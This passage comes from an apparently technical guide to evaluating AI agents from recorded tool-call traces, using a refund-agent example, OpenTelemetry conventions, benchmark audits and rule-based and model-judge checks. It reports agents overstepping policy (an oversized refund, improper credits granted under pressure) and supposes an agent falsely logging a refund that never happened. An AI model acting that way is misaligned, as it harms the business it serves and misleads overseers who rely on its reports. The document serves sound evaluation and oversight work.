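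The errors in Ghafouri's study were also planted, and neither study tested a frontier model, which might well miss fewer false statements. But a stronger model would not change the result for reply-only judges when the reply is the same.

### What log reading found behind benchmark scores

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) describe a fault that nobody had planted. They ran agents 21,730 times across nine models and nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. They then inspected the logs from four of the benchmarks with Docent, which uses a language model to search transcripts for behaviour that the user describes.

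For the airline tasks of τ-bench, they had used an agent from the benchmark's official code, which includes worked examples in its prompt. Through the log analysis, they found that some of these examples came from the test set. They had to discard all of that agent's results, after spending about $1,000 on the runs. They could also have found the leak by reading the example file carefully, but not by looking at the scores.

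The logs also showed differences between failures that the benchmark scored as zero, the same score an agent could have received for doing nothing. In one airline run, Gemini 2.0 Flash refunded $200 for a delayed flight when the instructions allowed $100. In another, Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000.

In eight cases on AssistantBench, a set of web-research tasks, an agent came across the benchmark's answers online. In at least two of them, the agent continued the task without using what it had found. A judge needs the tool calls to tell whether an agent copied the answer or worked it out.

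Kapoor and colleagues checked samples of Docent's flags by hand on three benchmarks and found that 87%, 94% and 100% were right. They did not measure how many cases Docent missed, because many of the transcripts were too long and complex for people to search.

Several of the same researchers later returned to the τ-bench airline tasks with 13 newer and older models. The group, Kirgis and colleagues, had language models read the logs and then checked each task manually. They found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks, such as a reference answer that contradicted the airline's policy. Excluding these tasks raised the average share that an agent passed in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. This increase implies that agents almost never passed the excluded tasks five times in a row. That is partly because the search had started with tasks that nearly every agent failed.

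On 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same overall score, but according to the logs, GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in and grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade.

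## What a record of tool calls must contain

Kirgis and colleagues could count GPT-4 Turbo's improper credits only because the logs contained the agent's actions. Developers call the stored record of a run a trace, and a trace may leave out parts of the trajectory. Many developers collect traces to find out why an agent is slow or expensive, and for that they mostly need a record of what ran and for how long. A trace used to judge the refund run must also record that the order was eligible and that the refund was 108 dollars.

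### The fields and the questions they answer

| Field | Question it lets a judge answer | What the judge cannot tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | What did the customer want? | Whether the customer asked for a refund or an exchange |
| Policy in force | What did the rules require? | Whether 108 or 120 dollars was right |
| Tools on offer | What could the agent have done? | Whether the agent skipped the eligibility check or had no tool for it |
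| Tool name | Which steps did the agent take? | Whether it checked eligibility at all |
| Arguments | What exactly did it request? | Whether it refunded the right amount on the right order |
| Call identifier | Which result belongs to which call? | Which price belongs to which order, if the agent looked up two at once |
| Order and time | Did the evidence come before the action? | Whether the check came before the refund or after it |
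| Full result or error | What did the agent know? | Whether the order was eligible, and where the agent got the price |
| Whether data changed | Which calls had effects? | Whether a call only looked something up |
| Final reply | What did the agent tell the customer? | Whether it invented a promise or claimed a refund it never made |
| End state | What actually happened? | Whether the payment went through |

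The trace must include the policy that applied at the time of the run. If the shop raises the restocking fee to 15% next month, a judge that reads the new policy will calculate a refund of 102 dollars and reject the correct 108. The returns agent fetches the policy with a tool, so the trace needs only the full result of `get_policy` to capture it. If the developer writes the policy into the agent's instructions, the trace should include those instructions.

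A record needs the start and end times of each call, because some agents send several calls at once and the listed order can then mislead. Suppose the returns agent sends `check_eligibility` and `issue_refund` together. The trace may list the check first, but the agent requested the refund before seeing the check's result. The times would show that the refund began before the check finished.

A tool's name doesn't always show whether it changes data. A tool called `get_return_label` might also open a return. The safest record is the difference between the affected data before and after the call, which also reveals effects the agent didn't request. A shop can store just the few values that changed, since it can't copy its whole database before and after every call.

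For the fifth call in the refund run, the record could be as short as this:

```json
{
  "run": "run-0412",
  "step": 5,
  "call_id": "call-5",
  "tool": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": {"order": "A-1001", "amount": 108},
  "started": "2026-12-01T10:14:07Z",
  "ended": "2026-12-01T10:14:08Z",
  "result": {"status": "completed", "amount": 108},
  "error": null,
  "changed_data": true,
  "before": {"refunded_total": 0},
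  "after": {"refunded_total": 108}
}
```

The short form `issue_refund(108)` leaves out the order number, so a judge can't check that the refund went to the order the agent had looked up. The values under `before` and `after` come from the payment records, not from the tool. If the tool returned "completed" while the refunded total stayed at 0, the judge could see that the payment had failed and that the agent could not have known.

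The request, the policy, the list of tools and the final reply apply to the whole run, so the trace needs them only once. It should also include a reading of the payment records taken after the run ends, because a step after the refund could reverse it.

### Why the agent should not write the record

An agent's account of its own actions is a claim that the judge has to test. If the returns agent kept the log, it could falsely report success and log a refund that never happened. The execution consistency test would then compare two of the agent's claims with each other, and the run would pass.

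The program that runs the tools is better placed than the agent to write the record, because it can store each call and result without relying on the agent's description. The agent's messages and reasoning are still worth keeping, provided the record labels them as the agent's own words. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the record.

Even a record written by software can have gaps. For example, a single call to a tool named `run_command` may start a script that issues ten refunds. The tool name is almost no help here, so the judge has to rely on the arguments and the end state.

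### Spans and the OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open framework for collecting traces and other operating data from any company's software. It records each operation as a span, which has a name, a start and end time, a status, a link to the operation that contains it, and a list of named values called attributes. The project's conventions for generative AI standardize the names of spans and attributes so that one company's software can read traces from another's.

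OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define an `invoke_agent` span, which can cover the whole run and include the agent's name and version. The refund run would have six `chat` spans inside it, one for each time the model produced output, and five `execute_tool` spans. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* list what an `execute_tool` span may contain. In the text of April 2026, the main attributes were:

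| Attribute | Requirement | Value for the refund |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | Required | `execute_tool` |
| `error.type` | Required if the call failed | None here; `timeout`, for example |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | Recommended | `issue_refund` |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | Recommended if available | `call-5` |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Opt-in | Order A-1001, 108 dollars |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Opt-in | Refund completed |

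Opt-in means the software leaves the attribute out unless the developer switches it on. A span can therefore follow the conventions fully without containing the refund amount or the tool's result. A default trace with tool names would show a judge that the agent called `check_eligibility` before `issue_refund`, but not whether the order was eligible or whether the agent refunded 108 dollars or 120.

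The agent's instructions, the customer's messages, the agent's replies and the list of available tools are also opt-in. OpenTelemetry advises against recording the list of tools by default because it can be large.

Even with everything switched on, the record of a failed call may lack the full error message. The result attribute is only for calls that succeeded, and `error.type` holds a broad class of error. A judge needs the full message because "order not eligible" and "payment service unavailable" require different replies to the customer, so developers should check that their software stores it somewhere in the span. After a `timeout`, even the message isn't enough, because the payment may have gone through before the connection dropped, and only the end state can show whether it did.

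The `execute_tool` span has no standard attribute for whether a call changed data, or for the state before and after it. The attribute for tool type has the values `function`, `extension` and `datastore`, which do not separate reading from writing. TinyFish points out in a commentary on the conventions that they identify the software that ran, but not who authorised it or under what constraints. Developers have to add these fields themselves.

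A missing span is also ambiguous. Under the conventions, software libraries should record tool calls where they can, and developers are encouraged to record by hand any calls that the libraries miss. If a trace has no span for `check_eligibility`, the agent may have skipped the check, or the developer may have forgotten to record that tool. Turning on recording of the model's messages can help, because they contain its requests for tool calls, which the judge can compare with the recorded spans.

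Automatic retries can also hide an action. Holloran (2026) explains in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* that one span should cover a model call and any retries. If a refund tool were traced this way, one span could hide two payments, so each attempted write should have its own record.

The standard is not yet stable. OpenTelemetry's official notice, *Moved*, directs readers to a separate repository for the generative AI conventions. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the move took place in June 2026 and that the new repository had no official release by 21 August. On 4 December, Holloran reported that everything in the repository still had the status "Development", so names can change. The setting that controls content still defaulted to `NO_CONTENT`.

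Companies are adopting the conventions' underlying framework anyway. Smith (2026) reported in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic added OpenTelemetry export for traces from Claude-based agents in October, as a public beta. Under the April text, existing libraries are to keep producing their old version of the conventions by default, so two traces of the same run may use different names for the same field. A developer who feeds traces to a judge should store the version of the conventions with them.

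OpenInference is a separate set of conventions for AI applications that builds on OpenTelemetry. It classifies spans by the kind of AI operation. *GenAI Semantic Conventions*, a guide to both sets, lists the general fields `input.value` and `output.value` for an operation's input and output. For a tool call, these could hold much the same content as OpenTelemetry's arguments and result. The choice between the two standards probably matters less for judging than whether the developer has turned on recording of this content.

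### Detecting a failure and finding its source

Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, measured how much worse models perform when a trace is incomplete. Their simulated workflows each update one record, such as an order or a support ticket, and then verify the result. In a faulty run, one component selects a valid reference to the wrong record. A later step looks up the reference, the update succeeds on the wrong record, and a final check reports the mismatch. The returns agent would make a similar error if it picked the wrong one of a customer's two orders and then handled that order correctly.

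The set has 96 clean runs and 216 faulty ones. The faulty runs come in pairs that differ only in where the fault began. Five models (Claude Opus 5, Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) read each run in six versions, and had to decide whether it contained a fault and which step had introduced it. The ranges below run from the worst model to the best:

| Version of the trace | What it keeps | Detection (F1) | Correct originating step |
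|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Everything except the answers | 99.3–100% | 33.8–97.2% |
| Metadata | Step identities, statuses, links, tool names and arguments | 99.5–100% | At most 0.5% |
| OpenTelemetry-compatible | General fields for identity, tools, observations, statuses and links | 99.5–100% | At most 0.5% |
| OpenInference-compatible | The same general fields | 99.5–100% | At most 0.5% |
| Structural | Step types, statuses and links | 82.7–100% | 0% |
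| Content-redacted | Step identities, statuses and links, with a placeholder for all content | 78.9–100% | At most 0.5% |

(The lowest detection scores are worse than they look. Because 216 of the 312 runs are faulty, a model that flagged every run would score about 82%.)

With the metadata version and the two standard-compatible versions, the models mistook a symptom, the update to the wrong record, for the cause in 98% to 99% of cases.

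Detection stayed easy because the workflow's own final check had already caught the fault. No such check flags a corrupt success or a wrong refund from a permissive tool, so the near-perfect detection scores don't show that a thin trace is enough to judge the refund run.

To find out which fields mattered, Zhu and Pu removed one group of fields at a time from 216 of the runs, 144 of them faulty. Without the decision content (the reference that the component had selected), every model's accuracy at identifying the step where the fault originated fell to zero. Part of this drop follows from the design, because the two runs in a pair become identical without that field but have different correct answers, so a model can expect to get at most half of them right. The models got none right because they nearly always blamed the later step that looked up the reference.

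The provenance fields, which include the registry that shows which record each reference points to, came next in importance. Without them, accuracy ranged from 9% to 66%, compared with 40% to 100% on the full traces of the same runs. Identity fields, such as which component performed a step, mattered too. Accuracy was 6% to 62% on traces with only the decision, the provenance and the final check, and adding identity raised it to between 86% and 100%.

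Removing tool inputs, tool results and state changes did little harm, and four of the five models did at least as well without them. However, these workflows record the faulty choice in a separate field, while the returns agent's choice of order and amount appears in the arguments of its calls, so its trace still needs to include them.

The results are also weak evidence of how good the two standards are. Zhu and Pu kept only fields with a direct, general equivalent in the conventions, used the same set for both standards, and did not discuss opt-in content. If the opt-in messages, arguments and results were recorded, an OpenTelemetry trace could well include the faulty choice, provided the component had written it in one of them. The 0.5% is best read as a warning about traces that record little.

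Judges can miss the fault even with full content. On 218 failed runs from three existing agent systems, with unplanted faults, the five models identified the decisive step in 10% to 24% of cases with full content and in none with the content redacted. Scores on the main set were much higher, probably in part because that set is simpler, with synthetic runs that all involve the same kind of fault. Redaction had a similar effect in a small pilot with a second kind of planted fault, where GPT-5.6 Sol found the source of 23 of 25 faults with the full trace and of none without the decision content.

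Zhu and Pu also tested whether models abstain when a trace is insufficient. They used pairs of runs with different sources but identical visible traces, and told the models to abstain if the evidence did not single out one step. No model named a step when the traces were nearly bare. With more fields, but still without the deciding one, Claude Opus 5 named a step in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44% and GPT-5.5 in 88%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named one in every case.

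Instructions to begin by ruling out the alternatives lowered the first three rates to 0%, 14% and 39%, but had no effect on the other two. With these instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol also abstained in 34% of the cases where the evidence was sufficient, up from 24%. Since a judge may guess when a trace merely looks complete, it seems safer to have a program check that the required fields are present before the judge sees the run.

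### Storage, redaction and truncated results

The conventions leave content out by default because recording everything creates problems. Tool results can be long, and some storage systems limit the size of an attribute. The refund trace would also contain the customer's name, address and payment details, and people who maintain the software may have access to traces but not to customer records.

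OpenTelemetry describes two ways to store the content. A developer can put it directly in the spans, which suits testing before release. For live systems with sensitive data or large volumes, the conventions recommend storing it separately and putting a reference in the span, so that the shop can restrict who reads it. The judge then needs access to both stores, and the shop has to keep the content for as long as it may want to judge the run. The April text did not yet define a common way to write these references.

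Some systems save space by keeping only a sample of traces. A random sample still gives a fair estimate of how often the agent fails, but one that favours runs with errors gives a biased estimate because it tends to miss corrupt successes, in which every tool may have returned "completed".

Redaction should preserve the differences between values that the judge has to compare. If the software replaces every value with the same placeholder, the judge cannot tell whether the agent looked up one order and refunded another. Using a consistent label, such as `ORDER_1` wherever that order number occurs, hides the number but still lets the judge match the calls. Labels don't work for amounts when the judge has to check arithmetic, such as a 10% deduction from 120, but the price of a pair of headphones is rarely sensitive once the customer's details are removed.

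A judge almost never needs the value of a password or an access key. A placeholder such as `ACCESS_KEY` is enough to show that the agent sent a key to the customer. The conventions let developers supply a function that edits messages before the software stores them. This function must also cover the tool spans, because a card number removed from the messages may remain in a tool's arguments.

Truncation can lead a judge to reject a correct run or pass a faulty one. If the stored policy is cut off before the restocking fee, the judge can't see the reason for the 12-dollar deduction and may reject a correct refund. The judge may also pass a run that skipped the eligibility check if the cut removes the eligibility rule. Recording the original length at least shows that something is missing.

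The trace should also show whether the agent received the full text of a tool's result. Some programs shorten long results before passing them to the model, and an agent that never saw the fee rule has made a different mistake from one that ignored it. With opt-in content capture turned on, an OpenTelemetry trace can record both what the tool returned, in the `execute_tool` span, and what the model received, in the input messages of the next `chat` span.

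## Checking tool calls and the end state by rule

If a trace records the calls, their arguments and the end state, a program can check many things about the run without a judge. The program costs almost nothing to run and returns the same result every time. It can compare the calls with a reference list, compare the end state with the correct one, or check whether the run followed rules about the order of events.

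### Comparing the calls with a reference list

A reference list contains the calls that a correct run should make. For the refund example, it could be the five calls `get_customer`, `lookup_order`, `get_policy`, `check_eligibility` and `issue_refund(108)`. Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* defines three pass-or-fail comparisons:

- **Exact match:** the agent made the same calls in the same order, and no others.
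- **In-order match:** the agent made all the reference calls in the right order, possibly with extra calls.
- **Any-order match:** the agent made all the reference calls in any order, possibly with extra calls.

It also defines two graded scores:

precision = matched calls / calls the agent made

recall = matched calls / calls in the reference

Here are six runs that depart from the reference in one way each:

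| What the agent does | Exact | In-order | Any-order | Precision | Recall | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skips `check_eligibility` | Fail | Fail | Fail | 4/4 = 1.0 | 4/5 = 0.8 | No |
| Looks up the order twice | Fail | Pass | Pass | 5/6 = 0.83 | 5/5 = 1.0 | Yes |
| Issues the refund twice | Fail | Pass | Pass | 5/6 = 0.83 | 5/5 = 1.0 | No |
| Reads the policy before looking up the order | Fail | Fail | Pass | 5/5 = 1.0 | 5/5 = 1.0 | Yes |
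| Refunds first, then checks eligibility | Fail | Fail | Pass | 5/5 = 1.0 | 5/5 = 1.0 | No |
| Refunds 120 dollars | Fail | Fail | Fail | 4/5 = 0.8 | 4/5 = 0.8 | No |

The run with a second lookup and the run with a second refund get the same result on all five measures, although the lookup is harmless and the refund costs the shop 108 dollars. The run that reads the policy early and the run that checks eligibility too late also get the same results as each other. Microsoft's *Agent evaluators* also reports F1, which combines precision and recall, but F1 barely distinguishes the run without the eligibility check (0.89) from the run with the repeated lookup (0.91).

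The precision of 0.83 assumes that each reference call can match only one of the agent's calls. Google Cloud's definition counts the agent's calls that also appear in the reference. Taken literally, it counts both lookups and gives a precision of 6/6, so it would also miss a second refund. *AuditKIT* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation library that matches calls one to one.

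Settings with similar names can also differ between tools. Google Cloud's any-order match allows extra calls, but the `unordered` mode in LangChain's *How to evaluate your agent with trajectory evaluations* requires the same calls as the reference, in any order. LangChain's `superset` mode is the one that allows extra calls. Its `subset` mode passes a run if all its calls appear in the reference. This is meant to catch unnecessary calls, but it would pass a run that issues the refund without the eligibility check.

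Exact match is the default in ADK, Google's kit for building agents. ADK's *Evaluation Criteria* recommends trajectory matching for, among other things, checking that an update hasn't changed an agent's behaviour on established test cases. Exact match seems to suit this, since a failure means something changed. But it is a poor measure of quality, because a run with one unexpected step gets the same 0 as a run that is wrong throughout.

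### Comparing arguments

The run with the 120-dollar refund fails only if the program compares arguments, because its tool names match the reference exactly. Microsoft's evaluator accepts expected calls with or without parameters, so a developer could leave out the amount without realizing that a wrong refund would then pass.

Arora and colleagues offer three settings: the arguments must be identical, the agent's call must include every reference argument but may add others, or only the tool name counts. Requiring identical arguments is sensible for an order number and an amount but too strict for free text. If `issue_refund` also took a reason, "customer returned opened item" and "opened headphones sent back" would fail to match. A developer could leave the reason out of the reference and allow extra arguments, but then the program would also ignore an extra argument that sent the money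 to another account.

Another option is to list the accepted values for each argument, as the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard does. *M^3-Bench* (2025) instead converts each call to text and matches calls to the same tool by similarity, so a paraphrase can still match. This could be risky for amounts of money, because 180 looks a lot like 108. Its matching also credits an agent that makes a wrong call and later corrects it, which is reasonable for a lookup but less so for a payment.

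Looser comparisons can also let one call match several entries in the reference, so the way calls are paired with entries affects the result. Suppose the reference has a `lookup_order` call with any order number, followed by one with order A-1001. The agent looks up A-1001 and then A-2002. A program that pairs each call with the first entry that fits will use A-1001 for the "any order" entry, leave A-2002 unmatched, and report a missing call. Pairing A-2002 with the "any order" entry instead lets both calls match. Arora and colleagues avoid the error by searching for the pairing with the most matches. They found the simpler method in the code of three widely used tools, including LangChain's.

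### Allowing more than one correct order

Suppose the agent must open the customer's account first, look up the order before checking its eligibility, and issue the refund last. The policy call can then come before the order lookup, between the lookup and the eligibility check, or after the check. All three sequences are valid, but an in-order match against any one of them fails the other two.

One remedy is to store several reference routes. *AuditKIT* accepts a list of routes and scores the run against the one that fits best. Arora and colleagues warn that this gives optimistic scores, because the program uses the run itself to choose the route. The list can also get long, since five independent lookups can be made in 120 different orders.

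A partial order is more compact. It fixes only the orderings that matter and leaves the rest open. In *AuditKIT*, a developer can group the refund calls like this:

[[`get_customer`], [`lookup_order`, `get_policy`], [`check_eligibility`], [`issue_refund`]]

The calls inside a group are independent, and each group depends on the ones before it. This grouping allows two of the three valid orders but excludes the third, in which the agent reads the policy after the eligibility check. The grouping also helps with agents that send several calls at once. If the agent sends `check_eligibility` and `issue_refund` together, all five calls match and both precision and recall are 1.0. But a separate score measures the share of simultaneous batches whose matched calls all belong to one group, and it is 0 here because the two calls belong to different groups.

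Some methods that relax the order don't protect the eligibility check. *GRAFT* (2026), a paper on planning sequences of tools, includes a measure of the share of pairs of consecutive calls that follow a graph of permitted transitions. The agent is allowed to read the policy just before the refund, so the graph would need a transition from `get_policy` to `issue_refund`. An agent that looks up the order, reads the policy and refunds the money would then score 100% without checking eligibility, because a rule about consecutive calls can't require something to have happened earlier.

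*TIER* (2026) uses no reference. Its reward for training agents depends on whether the calls are well formed, name real tools, use valid parameters, run successfully and lead to the right answer. This allows any workable order of calls, but a permissive refund tool would also run successfully if the agent skipped the check.

### Comparing the end state

A state check ignores the route and compares the shop's records after the run with the correct records. For the refund, the correct state has one refund of 108 dollars on the order and no other change. τ-bench scores actions this way. Its successor τ²-bench also compares states, although there the simulated customer can act on the shared system too, so the end state depends on both parties. (A cruder rule, which researchers have tried on τ²-bench, flags a run if the task called for a change and the agent made none.)

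The comparison has to skip values that differ between correct runs, such as the time of the refund, but it should otherwise cover as much as possible. Checking only the refunded total would miss an agent that also changed the customer's address.

This check judges four of the six runs correctly. It passes the repeated lookup and the early policy reading, because lookups change nothing, and it fails the double refund and the 120-dollar refund. However, it wrongly passes both corrupt successes, the refund made without an eligibility check and the refund made before its eligibility check.

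State checks can also mark correct runs as failures. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. The agents in these benchmarks operate websites and desktop software. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model labelled every run from its full record, and two groups of people labelled 104 of the runs, including every one on which the models disagreed.

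They concluded that 23 of the 150 failure verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 of these, the agent had done the task but the checker rejected its work. The other seven came from broken tasks, such as one that required the battery level of a virtual machine with no battery.

| Benchmark | What the program checks | Correct work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of the machine and its applications | 8 of 57 |
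| WebArena | Answer text, web address and page state | 5 of 23 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus visual evidence | 3 of 23 |
| WorkArena | Records and fields in a business database | 0 of 24 |
| AssistantBench | Answer text against a reference answer | 0 of 23 |

WorkArena is the closest to the shop's payment records, so its result is encouraging. A database field probably has fewer acceptable values than a finished document on a desktop. But with only 24 runs, the true error rate could still be above 10%. The overall figure is also uncertain, because the share of verdicts called wrong on the 104 jointly reviewed runs ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% depending on who labelled them.

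Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so their audit does not measure how often such checks pass a bad run, which is the greater worry in the refund example.

In *AuditKIT*, a judge's opinion that the task is complete never overrides the state check, and the library records the disagreement. That seems the right default for a refund, where the records show whether the money moved. The disagreements are still worth reviewing by hand, since some will come from a mistake in the expected end state. *AuditKIT* also returns "unknown" when the trace has no end state, so a gap in the record doesn't count as a failure.

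### Rules over the order of events

The shop's policy requires an eligibility check before any refund, but neither the reference list nor the state check expresses this rule. Elkoussy and Perez designed AgentLTL for such rules. It builds on linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens before, after or eventually. A program evaluates each rule on the recorded calls and returns true or false.

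AgentLTL has a ready-made test, Before(a, b), which is true if the first call to a comes before the first call to b. The test is false if either call is missing, so used alone it would fail an agent that rightly refuses a refund on an ineligible order. The rule therefore needs a condition:

Called(`issue_refund`) → Before(`check_eligibility`, `issue_refund`)

A rule can require the agent to check eligibility before issuing a refund. This rule fails the run with no check and the run with a late check, and passes the other four. Together with the state check, it gives the right verdict on all six runs in the table, which none of the reference comparisons does.

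The rule still has a gap, because it compares only the first call to each tool. Suppose a customer returns two eligible orders, and the agent checks and refunds one, then refunds the other without checking it. The rule passes and the end state is correct. A stricter version applies to each refunded order o separately:

∀o: ¬refund(o) W eligible(o)

The symbol ¬ means "not", and W means "until, if ever". Under the formula, the agent must not refund an order until a check on that order has returned "eligible". AgentLTL supports statements about every item in a trace, and a developer can write refund(o) and eligible(o) as small functions.

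A program can also enforce this rule while the agent is working by blocking any refund request made without a check, since nothing the agent does later can repair that violation. The program can check a rule such as "every refund is eventually followed by a confirmation" only when the run is over. When Elkoussy and Perez blocked violating calls and warned the agent, compliance rose in five of seven models but fell in two that had been among the most compliant. For three of the seven, a harsher version that ended the run after repeated violations led to lower compliance than either the warnings or no blocking.

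To combine several rules into one score, AgentLTL gives each a weight:

compliance = 1 − (weight of violated rules / weight of all rules)

The score depends heavily on the weights. In Elkoussy and Perez's benchmark, a rule about the order of two calls and a rule about the number of calls each have weight 3, while a rule about exact computed arguments has weight 1. With one rule of each kind for the refund, an agent that skips the eligibility check would score 1 − 3/7, or 0.57, and an agent that refunds 120 dollars would score 0.86. They kept the weight on exact arguments low so that one early arithmetic error wouldn't lower the score too much. A shop would probably want a wrong refund to count for more, or to fail the run.

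On that benchmark, which uses made-up arithmetic tools, a model's accuracy often didn't match how well it followed the procedure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94% of tasks correctly but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of calls. Qwen3-Next-80B had a higher compliance score than DeepSeek-V4-Pro (0.87 versus 0.74) but answered only 43% of tasks correctly. The ordering rules come from a single reference run for each task, so some violations may be harmless reorderings.

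Someone also has to write the rules. *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark for tool use under constraints, uses a language model to turn a written requirement into lists of the form "this tool, then that tool". This saves work, but a mistake in a rule will affect the verdict on every run, so a person who knows the policy should read the rules before they are used. Where a clear ordering rule exists, there is little reason to have a model judge apply it. Even so, one of the sample questions for a model judge in ADK's documentation is whether the agent called one tool before another.

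### A rule and a judge on the same traces

Elkoussy and Perez also compared a rule with a judge, but their rule concerned evidence rather than order. Three models answered questions about where a function or class is defined in 16 Python projects, producing 1,917 usable traces. The rule required every file path, function name and identifier in the answer to appear in a file the agent had opened. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, saw the question, trace and answer, and decided whether the trace supported every claim. It gave five verdicts per trace, which Elkoussy and Perez averaged.

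The rule and the judge agreed on 77.6% of traces, yet Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09. Both figures can be true because both graders rejected most answers. The rule accepted 20.9% and the judge 6.4%. Two graders with those rates who decided at random would agree on

0.209 × 0.064 + 0.791 × 0.936 ≈ 0.754

of the traces. The observed agreement is only about two percentage points higher, and (0.776 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754) is about 0.09. The same figures imply roughly this split:

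| | Judge: supported | Judge: not supported |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule: supported** | 2.5% | 18.4% |
| **Rule: not supported** | 3.9% | 75.2% |

The rule and the judge both accepted about one in ten of the answers that at least one of them accepted. Elkoussy and Perez interpret this result as the judge treating the rule as necessary but not sufficient. That doesn't fit the numbers well, because more than half of the answers the judge accepted fail the rule.

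Some of the disagreement comes from how the rule works. An answer of "I don't know" contains no names, so it passes automatically. When the prompt told agents to refuse if they lacked evidence, 92% of Qwen3.5-397B's passing answers were refusals. The rule also passes an agent that opens the wrong file and names it as the answer, because the file's path appears in the trace. A name seen only in a directory listing fails the rule, but the judge's instructions let it count any tool result as evidence. Long answers are also more likely to fail the rule. One failed even though 53 of its 76 names appeared in the opened files.

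Nobody labelled the traces by hand for support, so the comparison can't show whether the rule or the judge was more accurate.

A second judge saw only the question and the answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. The results for the two judges, with the agents' ordinary prompt and with the strict one, were:

| Judge | Compared with | Ordinary prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the trace | The rule's verdict on support | 83.1% | 72.0% |
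| Sees only question and answer | Whether the answer was correct | 62.8% | 67.4% |

The two judges answered different questions, and Elkoussy and Perez scored them against different standards, so the higher figures in the top row are not evidence that seeing the trace made the judge better.

The results for individual models are more informative about the judge without the trace. With the ordinary prompt, 87.5% of the Qwen3.5-397B answers that this judge called correct were correct, compared with about half of all that model's answers. The judge's training data presumably covered some of these public projects. For the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the share was 11.5%, compared with 10.9% of all that model's answers, so the judge's approval carried almost no information. A judge's training data is unlikely to include a shop's private records, so the refund example looks more like the Qwen3.5-9B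 case.

### What rules cannot decide

Rules can check names, values and order, but they can't reliably check what a sentence means. Suppose the returns agent refunds 108 dollars but writes, "We could not process your refund of 108 dollars." The end state is right, the calls are in order, and the reply passes a text check for "108". A developer could add a rule that rejects any reply containing "could not", but it would also reject a correct reply such as "We could not refund the 12-dollar fee, but we have returned 108 dollars."

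Tone is even harder to check by rule. A program can count words or search for insults, but a reply can be curt or condescending without using any particular word. Free-text arguments are hard to check for the same reason. For example, a note to human staff can be accurate in every detail but leave out the one thing they need to know.

Fixed rules also can't determine whether an unlisted sequence of tool calls was reasonable. If `check_eligibility` is out of service, the agent might compare the delivery date with the return window in the policy, or hand the case to a person. Either choice could be sensible, depending on the policy's wording and what the agent told the customer. But a fixed rule would reject a refund that the agent based on the dates, and a state check that expects a refund would reject the handover. Strands Agents' *Trajectory Evaluator* combines rules with a model judge by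 giving the judge exact, in-order and any-order comparisons as tools. The judge can use these to detect a departure from the expected calls, then decide from the developer's written criteria whether it was justified.

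## Giving a language model the whole run to judge

When a rule cannot settle a question, such as whether the reply misleads the customer, a judge has to read the run. The judge's developer must decide what goes into the prompt, which questions the judge answers, and whether it reads the run all at once or one step at a time.

### What goes into the prompt

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a complete prompt for judging a whole run. The prompt contains the user's question, a description of the task, the tool definitions, and every message of the run in order, including the tool results. The messages are numbered, and a separate list gives the numbers of the agent's own messages, which are the only ones the judge labels.

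The refund run would have 13 messages, numbered 0 to 12. Message 0 holds the agent's instructions and message 1 the customer's request. The agent's five calls are messages 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, with a tool result after each, and its final reply is message 12. The judge can then output "message 10", and a program can find the refund without matching text. If the agent sends several calls in one message, each call should have its own number too.

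The judge gives each of the agent's messages +1 if it is correct and useful, −1 if it is wrong or harmful, and 0 if it is reasonable but gains little, such as a call that times out. After a mistake, every later step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unaffected. For example, if the agent looks up a speaker instead of the headphones, the steps it takes to refund the speaker also get −1, even if it handles the refund perfectly.

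Fan and colleagues tested this rule by having judges pick the best of eight runs on GAIA, a set of research questions that require web searches and other tools. Removing the rule lowered the accuracy of the chosen answers from 64.2% to 50.9% with one judge and from 58.5% to 52.8% with another. It raised accuracy from 49.1% to 52.8% with a third judge, which had been the least accurate of the three with the rule. The rule probably helps only if the judge can follow how one error leads to the next.

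A small exemption in a judge's prompt can greatly change how many faults it reports. Fan and colleagues tell the judge not to penalise an agent for writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. This was the most common violation AgentPex found in its Claude runs, so a judge with this exemption would have reported far fewer faults in those runs.

The prompt also requires the reasoning first and the labels last, in a fixed format that a program can read. This order makes sense because a language model generates text in sequence, so a label written first could not be based on the reasoning after it.

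A judge also needs the option to return "unresolved". According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), that is the correct verdict when the evidence does not distinguish between plausible causes. Without that option, a judge that reads a trace with a missing tool result has to guess.

### A rubric for the refund

A rubric is a list of questions with criteria for answering them. This one covers the refund:

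| Aspect | Question | A run that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Do the payment records show the right refund and no other change? | The tool reports "completed", but the payment failed |
| Tool choice | Did the agent make every call that the policy requires? | It never calls `check_eligibility` |
| Arguments | Do the order and account in each call match the request and the earlier results? | It refunds another of the customer's orders |
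| Order | Did each required call come before the action that depends on it? | It refunds first and checks eligibility afterwards |
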